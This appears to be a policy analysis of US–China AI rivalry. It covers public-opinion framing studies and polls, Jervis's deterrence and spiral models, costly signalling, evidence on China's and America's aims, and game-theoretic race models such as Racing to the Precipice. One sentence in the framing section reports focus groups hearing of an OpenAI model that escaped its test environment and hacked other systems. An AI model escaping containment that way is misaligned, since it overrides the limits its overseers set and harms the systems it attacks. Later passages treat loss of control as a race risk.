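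A small pilot suggests a similar effect for technology in general. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology such as AI or electric cars. For an advanced technology, average support was 3.5 when the owner was American, 2.9 when it came from a friendly country and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. The full study will survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, which should give more reliable estimates.

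Rivalry affects opinion in China too. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment in which reminding randomly chosen Chinese internet users of the technology conflict with the United States made them more willing to share their data. Chinese data help to train Chinese AI, so American pressure may have created a small, domestic form of the security dilemma by making those data a little easier for Chinese companies to collect.

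### Messages about a shared danger

Supporters of the shared-challenge framing have a different problem, because a danger that has not happened yet is hard to make vivid. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. This is awkward for advocates of an agreement with China, because lost jobs are a reason for domestic rules but hardly for a treaty.

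Describing real incidents may help persuade people that AI poses catastrophic risks. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the consultancy ran in July and August. Warnings from Musk and other heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and the groups began to take catastrophic risk seriously. Other parts of the script changed too, and focus groups cannot measure the size of an effect. Some conservative men objected to unilateral restraint because they worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

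Even a story about conflict might push people towards cooperation. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong pilot, readers of a scenario about an AI-driven war put the chance of a mutual US–China pause at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent without the scenario. The pilot had only 42 participants and asked what would happen rather than what should, so the result is only a reason to run a proper experiment.

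### What the polls show about racing and cooperating

Pollsters have asked Americans about the rivalry in many ways, which makes their polls a rough test of framing. Some asked only about leadership, including RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew. Others made people choose. Three such questions are a Fox News one reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), one from the polling firm Change Research reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz), and a Politico one summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

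| What the pollster asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more, and 37% gave 10 | RAND, spring 2025 |
| Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% little or none | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed | Balara, December 2025 |
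| Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | A majority in favour | Swartz, April 2026 |
| Slowing down and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk from AI | Split | Goddard, September 2026 |

RAND called its result a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a must-win contest. An advocate of a slowdown could quote the Fox News figure just as confidently. Neither figure is strong evidence of how people would weigh safety against the lead, because RAND mentioned no downside to leading and Fox News did not say that being careful would mean losing the lead. Politico stated the tradeoff, and respondents were split, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Change Research also stated the tradeoff and still found a majority for rules, perhaps because "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down. An earlier Change Research survey had found majorities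 for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's AI. Voters want both safety and the lead, and most seem to put safety first if doing so would weaken the lead only moderately.

General worry about AI is high and does not depend on mentioning China. In October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. A March poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, had a similar result, though an artists' coalition that campaigns on AI paid for it. In a Pew survey,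 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said leadership in AI was extremely or very important.

People do support international limits, but less strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI regulations with randomly varied features. Across the whole sample, a regulation that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. International rules beat national ones by only about three points. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their lean towards safety was too weak to rule out chance. The American and Chinese publics, whose governments would have to sign an agreement, are therefore among the least keen on international rules.

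Mistrust is the likely reason. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in both countries and found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and the rival government least. In the New Majority poll, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Inspections might address this concern about cheating, but better wording will not.

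### Why the effects may not last

In most framing experiments people hear one side and answer at once, while officials in Washington hear several sides for years. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), with experiments on limiting a city's growth and on letting a hate group hold a rally. A strong frame changed the opinions of people who heard it alone, but people who heard equally strong frames from both sides ended up close to those who had heard neither. Repeating a weak frame did little. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman added delays of days or weeks between messages, and most people then followed the most recent one because the effect of the earlier ones had faded.

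Timing therefore matters. If an official reads both framings in one briefing, they may largely cancel out, but a containment memo read the night before the decision has an advantage over a shared-challenge memo read a month earlier. Putting both cases in the same document is a sensible precaution.

People can also keep a firm view after hearing both sides. In the summer of 2025 CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 Americans the strongest arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it. Afterwards 74 percent favoured the treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. Gallup's poll, published the same year, found 53 percent in favour of building such weapons if others do so first, but someone could hold both views without contradiction.

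The evidence that metaphors change people's decisions is shakier than the evidence for gain and loss framing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, found that people who read about crime as a "beast" wanted more policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments with better controls and found that the metaphor had no effect. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever word the text used. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later defended a smaller effect. Replacing "race" with another noun may therefore not change many minds if the rest of the text stays the same.

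Polling on an AI pause suggests that some wording effects are small. In 2023, YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause, depending on the framing, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question but wrote that "some" technology leaders, instead of more than 1,000, had signed a letter calling for a pause. It estimated support at 51 percent, though sampling differences may explain part of that gap.

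Few experiments have tested the people who would make these decisions. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that framing strongly affected their choices about risk. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared how elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments and found that their responses were usually similar. Expertise therefore probably doesn't protect officials much against framing effects. But a minister answering a survey has no staff, classified briefing or allies to consult. War games reproduce more of the conditions in which ministers decide, though with few players. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and professional jobs cared somewhat less about putting safety first, so a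 poll of the whole public may overstate how cautious officials will be.

### What size of effect to assume

An adviser can reasonably expect one unanswered message about China and AI to shift public support by five to ten percentage points. The AI evidence supports a shift of about fifteen points at most, and a shift that large probably requires a new fact, such as a rival's weapon, as well as new wording. If the other side replies competently, zero to five points is a better guess. The adviser can also assume that a containment message has little effect on support for joint limits, since neither the 2018 survey nor *AI on the Battlefield?* found an effect. The same figures are the best available for senior officials, but with a wider margin of error. These estimates are judgements based on thin evidence, and a good experiment on officials could change them.

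Shifts of this size matter when opinion is close. A testing agreement with 65 percent support would keep its majority if a hostile campaign lowered support by five points, but one with 52 percent would not. A new slogan would not win over 20 percent of the public, so a plan that needs that many more supporters has to change, for example by adding the inspections or safeguards that sceptics say they want.

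## How to judge whether a rival seeks dominance or security

Concessions help a rival dominate if that is its aim, but threats give it a reason to arm if it mainly wants to be safe. An adviser therefore needs a way to tell which aim a rival has, and the best tools come from political scientists who studied the Cold War and the two world wars.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* gives two accounts of how conflicts begin, summarised in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. In the spiral model, a government uses threats and punishment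 to improve its rival's behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and arms itself. The government then decides that the punishment was too mild and adds to it, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war.

Under the deterrence model, firmness is the right policy and conciliation is dangerous, while the reverse is true under the spiral model. A compromise between the two isn't necessarily safer, because a mild threat may frighten a nervous rival without stopping an ambitious one.

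The same behaviour can also fit both models. After the United States restricted chip exports, China put enormous effort into making its own. This could be preparation to challenge the United States without depending on it, as in the deterrence model, or an attempt to replace a lost supplier with a safer one, as in the spiral model.

Governments tend to prefer the more hostile reading of a rival's motives. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a government that knows its own weapons are defensive often assumes the rival knows this too, so it takes any objection to them as a sign of guilt. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson did not consider that an innocent nation might be afraid, and said that any nation that felt threatened should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

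The handout lists conditions that help in choosing between the models. Threats are safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it. A state that is expanding but sincerely feels wronged may react to firmness much as a frightened state would. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, because it is more likely to credit its own threats for them. They are also riskier when they add to the rival's power.

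The last condition is especially useful for AI. Giving China advanced chips would add to what it could do next, but holding regular meetings or stating that China has a right to develop AI would not. Even an adviser who is unsure of China's aims can rank possible concessions by how much harm they would do if those aims were hostile.

A state can also want both safety and advantage. In a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian argues that the rivalry in military AI is more than a security dilemma, because both countries hope the technology will improve their position, not just preserve it. If he is right, dominance and security are two ends of a scale, and an adviser has to judge roughly where the rival stands between them.

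### The missile gap and appeasement

American leaders made an expensive mistake between 1957 and 1961 by overestimating the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Moscow could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had several dozen.

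The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could build, and many Americans assumed that a hostile government would build as much as it could. Khrushchev was actually behind and was bluffing. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 Khrushchev placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to offset the American lead. The American build-up continued after the United States learned that the Soviets were not ahead, so the false estimate was not its only cause.

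Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, but in March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced a force of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. Three months later Britain agreed that Germany could have a navy 35 percent as large as its own. The historian Berenice Carroll estimated that Germany spent about 17 percent of its national income on the military in 1938, compared with 8 percent for Britain. At Munich that September, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. The concession added to Hitler's power. Six months later he occupied the rest of the Czech lands and boasted of capturing 469 tanks and more than 1,500 aircraft.

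Jervis traces the British mistake partly to the lessons of the First World War. Many in Britain thought needless hostility had caused that war, so they were ready to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Some historians defend appeasement because it gave Britain time to build fighters and radar, but Germany was also arming then.

A better test compares what a rival has with what it needs for defence. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain used it in January 1939, when Benito Mussolini told him that German rearmament was defensive. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully. "She could not want any further armaments for defensive purposes", he said, and asked what they were for. By this test, an accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1960 would have calmed an American analyst, and German military spending should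 have alarmed a British one well before Munich.

### Whether AI favours attack, and whether anyone can tell

In a 1978 article, Jervis asks two questions about weapons. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If it does, waiting is dangerous, and even a peaceful state may feel it has to arm or strike first. The second is whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning. The worst combination is when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look the same, because a state that wants only safety then has to behave like an aggressor.

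The first question does not yet have a clear answer for AI. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or a defender fix them, so the balance between attack and defense depends on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders act. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, but Qi warns that AI could weaken this protection by making hidden forces easier to find. The stronger side might then be tempted to strike first, and the weaker side might fear losing its weapons unless it used them.

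Beliefs matter here as much as technology. If officials think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, they will think waiting is too dangerous, even if they are wrong. Jervis describes a similar dispute over how dangerous it would be to fall behind on the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

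Jervis's second question, whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, is hard to answer for AI. His clearest examples of defensive weapons are fortifications, because they cannot move into enemy territory. An AI model, however, is easy to copy, move and retrain, and the same data centre can be used to schedule factory work one month and analyse military targets the next. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which moves commercial advances into military use, makes civilian and military AI harder to separate.

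Chamberlain's test is also hard to apply because nobody knows how much compute a country needs to be safe. In 1930 Japan argued that it needed 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans offered 60 percent, but neither Washington nor Beijing could defend a similar figure for chips today.

Still, Jervis quotes the British foreign secretary John Simon, who argued that some cases are clearly offensive or defensive even if nobody can draw an exact line between the two. Fixing the software in a country's own hospitals is almost purely defensive, while building AI to track another country's nuclear submarines threatens that country's ability to retaliate. An adviser will learn more from cases like these than from the size of the rival's AI sector. But even clear defences can help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west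 to keep France out while Germany gained influence in central Europe. Excellent cyber defences could likewise free an ambitious government to expand its influence.

### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can show it is peaceful through costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state is willing to take but that a state planning to exploit its rival would usually find too damaging to its plans. The step must give up enough to deter an exploitative state without being so risky that a trustworthy one refuses as well. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been unlikely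 to give those up.

A made-up example shows how much the cost matters. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival mainly wants security. The rival agrees to a hotline, which the adviser thinks 90 percent of security-seeking governments would accept, but so would 85 percent of dominance-seeking ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this rival wants security rises only to 41 percent:

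0.40 × 0.90 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41

A government might think there is a 40 percent chance that its rival seeks security rather than dominance, and then see the rival admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres. If 60 percent of security seekers would do that but only 10 percent of dominance seekers would, the chance that the rival seeks security rises to 80 percent. The rise is this large mainly because most dominance seekers would refuse inspection.

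A government seeking dominance could have sent most of the AI signals of 2026 while giving up almost nothing. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes".

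The incident channel may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it reveals little about either side's aims. Even a signed treaty can be weak evidence of a state's aims if nobody checks compliance, as Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

A pause in AI development would leave the United States in the lead and China behind, so China might refuse one even if it seeks only security, for fear of staying behind permanently. A Chinese refusal is therefore weaker evidence of hostile aims than an American refusal of the same deal would be.

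### China's record

Much of the case that China seeks dominance rests on what its leaders say. China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance". He cited an economic strategy designed to make China independent of other countries while making them depend on China, and quoted Xi telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI".

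Articles in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, use similar language. One by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) is titled *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), Yu (2026) wrote of winning "strategic initiative" and described how quickly Chinese companies could overtake their rivals.

A frightened country that was behind would probably talk in much the same way. The "commanding heights" in Yu's article are in industrial applications, a narrower goal than command of the most powerful AI. Chhabra heads national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports strict chip controls. Even if his facts are right, his conclusion goes well beyond them.

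The military evidence of China's ambitions is harder to dismiss. Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces. He wants the military largely modernised by 2035 and "world-class" by the middle of the century. China also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out force, so it wants to change the status quo in at least one place. Its military use of AI could be dangerous in a regional war, but this evidence does not show that China wants to dominate the world.

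China's surveillance of its citizens is better evidence of how bad Chinese dominance would be than of how likely Beijing is to seek it. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leadership's greatest worry about AI is that people will use it against the regime. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI could threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security". A government with those fears would want to monitor its citizens whatever its plans abroad.

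The evidence for an economic aim is more specific. Under the AI+ Initiative, the government wants to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, has a full chapter on computing power and mentions AI 52 times, but its only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths".

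China also has urgent domestic reasons to want productive machines. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and youth unemployment is 19 percent. Liu and Tan (2026) likewise conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* that China is motivated less by global dominance than by its aims for its own development.

In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chan (2026) says that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. According to the testimony, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), that American private investment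 in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's. She added that this figure excludes Chinese state funds, so the total gap is smaller.

Low spending is ambiguous, though, because Chinese laboratories lack capital and access to the best chips, and might spend far more if they could. A better indicator is whether the government centralises the available compute, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted move to do so. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, also found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

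In chipmaking, China does have something like a Manhattan Project, according to Chan. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 domestic chips had taken 41 percent. Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Chan credits two rounds of American controls with accelerating this effort, which supports the spiral model. But the ambition predates those controls. The effort is decades old, and in 2014 Beijing was already aiming to lead every major part of the industry by 2030.

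The overall record fits a government that wants industrial strength, a powerful military and independence from American suppliers better than one racing to AGI to rule the world. This judgement is fairly secure for China's civilian policy but much less so for its military plans, which are mostly secret. Economic strength can still be used to coerce other countries. China dominates the refining of 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks for energy and related technologies, and it has put export controls on half of the 20.

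### What changed during 2026

Some of the evidence for a cautious China has quickly become dated. The Wire China article dates from 2025, when most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Chinese laboratory leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general approach "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

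Official concern about the technology has also grown. In February, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first in work on superintelligence. China Daily published the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry". In September, VandeHei wrote that Beijing wasn't worried about rogue AI wiping out humanity. But in mid-November, *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that differ from people's and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, however, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

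On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little. Xi had already agreed with Biden in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, so part of the new agreement may restate that promise in broader words.

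Chinese companies have become more ambitious, while the party has become more willing to discuss the danger. Neither change is enough to establish China's aims, because a government that comes to believe in superintelligence has more reason both to race for it and to want limits on everyone, including itself. An adviser who says that China isn't racing to AGI should now give the date of the evidence and say whether they mean companies or the state.

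### American conduct as Beijing might read it

A Chinese analyst could apply the same tests to the United States. The American record on declared aims looks worse than China's. The 2025 American plan openly calls for dominance, and Transformer quotes a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference who said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The analyst could also quote Chhabra, who asked how the United States could keep China behind in key technologies "for as long as possible".

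American actions would worry the analyst more. Cai divides American policy into three stages. The first Trump administration restricted particular firms, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the whole process of building frontier AI, from chip design and factories to software and memory. It promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies, but the controls kept spreading to more of them. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to run on American chips, models and standards. All three administrations increased the pressure despite their different politics, so a Chinese analyst could easily conclude that the hostility is permanent.

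American capabilities also look threatening. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Li (2026) warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that such a breakthrough, with power concentrated in a few technology giants, could intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Washington is also using frontier models in national research on energy and materials through its Genesis Mission. One test for a state AGI project is whether the state is concentrating resources on the most capable models. That test casts doubt on a Chinese project but gives a more worrying result for the United States, even though private companies provide most of the money there.

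American officials would reply that they want to keep advanced chips away from China's military and that a democracy would use its lead responsibly. They may be sincere, but Beijing can't observe their motives, just as Moscow couldn't observe Acheson's. The MIT handout describes a habit that makes this worse. Governments tend to think that circumstances forced their own harsh actions and that the other side knows it, so they see the rival's response as unprovoked malice. Washington can explain each new control as a response to distillation or chip smuggling, and Beijing can explain its chip programme as a response to the controls.

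Beijing could also be misreading American policy, which looks like one long plan from outside but, by Cai's account, involves constant quarrels. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China while Anthropic wants tighter controls, and the Commerce Department worries about lost markets while the Defense Department worries about worst cases. Chinese policy also comes from companies, ministries and armed forces with different interests, so American readers who accept that Washington has no single master plan should be slow to assume that Beijing has one.

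### Observations that would separate the readings

The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki quotes Jervis advising people who debate policy to ask which actions by the adversary would test their view. The table applies that advice to China. Each row describes behaviour that is noticeably more likely from a government seeking dominance than from one seeking security, or the reverse, though none of it is proof.

| What to watch | More likely if China seeks dominance | More likely if China seeks security or growth | Available in December 2026? |
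|---|---|---|---|
| Control of compute | The state gathers the best chips for a secret frontier project. | Chips stay spread across companies and practical uses. | Partly. No such project is visible, but a hidden one is possible. |
| Use of additional chips | The military and the largest training runs get them first. | Most go to industry and services. | Partly. Sales of foreign chips offer a test, but final uses are hard to trace. |
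| Response to an American concession | Beijing accepts it and demands more. | Beijing answers with restraint of its own. | No. Past deals mixed chips with minerals and tariffs. |
| Response to inspection on equal terms | Beijing refuses even when its fear of spying is met. | Beijing accepts, perhaps after a trial. | No. Neither government has made a serious offer. |
| AI and nuclear forces | China invests heavily in finding American submarines. | China concentrates on protecting its own forces. | Mostly no. Promises of human control are public, but military programmes are secret. |
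| Conduct after catching up | China closes its best models and uses other countries' dependence as leverage. | China keeps sharing models on stable terms. | Not yet for AI. Its mineral controls are a worrying precedent, though Beijing can call them retaliation. |

The United States could make the third and fourth observations by making China a small offer and watching its response. Jervis recommended dividing a large bargain into a series of small exchanges, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. A useful first offer, such as a mutual visit to a single data centre, would require a hostile government to give something up and would not give China more chips. If China refused, an adviser would need to know whether it objected to the limit or to the risk of spying, so the offer should protect commercial and military secrets from the start.

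## How to work out each side's incentive to race or hold back

A government that wants only safety may still race to build AI if it expects its rival to race, so knowing a government's aims is not enough to predict what it will do. An adviser can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out whether each government does better by racing or holding back. The adviser first estimates how much each outcome is worth to each government. These numbers are rough judgements, but writing them down shows which of them a policy depends on.

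### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The table gives the scores for one country, and the scores for the other are the same. Higher scores are better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is the best outcome for each country. Racing alone brings an advantage but also some danger, and holding back alone is worst because the rival takes the lead. Each country therefore does best by matching the other. Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call a situation with these payoffs an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

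To find out how much trust restraint requires, let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is the better choice only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3.

This threshold is high enough that even an adviser who is 80 percent sure the rival mainly wants security may not reach it, because a security seeker can race out of fear. If 90 percent of security seekers would hold back and no dominance seekers would, the probability p that the rival holds back is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is barely enough.

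Changing one number at a time shows what matters most.

| Change to the example | Best choice | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| None | Match the rival | Above 2/3 |
| Racing alone is worth 5, not 3 | Always race | No amount is enough |
| Holding back alone is worth 1, not 0, because verification exposes cheating early | Match the rival | Above 1/2 |
| Holding back alone is worth −6, because the winner would dominate the loser | Match the rival | Above 8/9 |
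| A joint race is worth −1, not 2 | Always hold back | None |

When racing alone is worth 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Protecting the side that holds back would not solve this, because racing alone would still be worth more than holding back together. Verification would also have to reduce what a cheater gains, for example by giving the other side time to respond.

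Each framing is in effect a claim about these numbers. Supporters of containment usually argue that racing alone is worth a lot and that holding back alone would be terrible. Only the first claim can make racing the best choice whatever the rival does. If an adviser shows only that holding back alone would be terrible, the right conclusion is that restraint needs stronger assurances. Many supporters of containment also make a claim about p, that Beijing would not keep its word.

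Supporters of the shared-challenge framing argue that a joint race is worth very little, but they need to say whether the danger comes from the race or from the technology. The −1 in the last row makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, but only because one racer is assumed to be much safer than two. If a single racer could also lose control of its AI, the country that held back would suffer too. If racing alone is then worth 1 and holding back alone −2, trust matters again, although a 25 percent chance that the rival holds back is now enough to justify restraint.

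### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, examines how much safety competitors give up to win. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

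The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. But with n teams, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins less safe. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the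 time.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to discourage the runner-up from overtaking it. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, its safety level s, and the enmity between the teams e. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the safety level the leader chooses.

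In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
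| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and so does making skill more important. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. This is a poor argument for secrecy between governments, because the teams in the model choose only once and cannot respond to each other or make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

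### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who say that nobody can risk stopping usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents their view this way, then rejects it. One of its objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The worked example treats p as fixed, but a country's own policy can lower it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a formula for telling the two games apart. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

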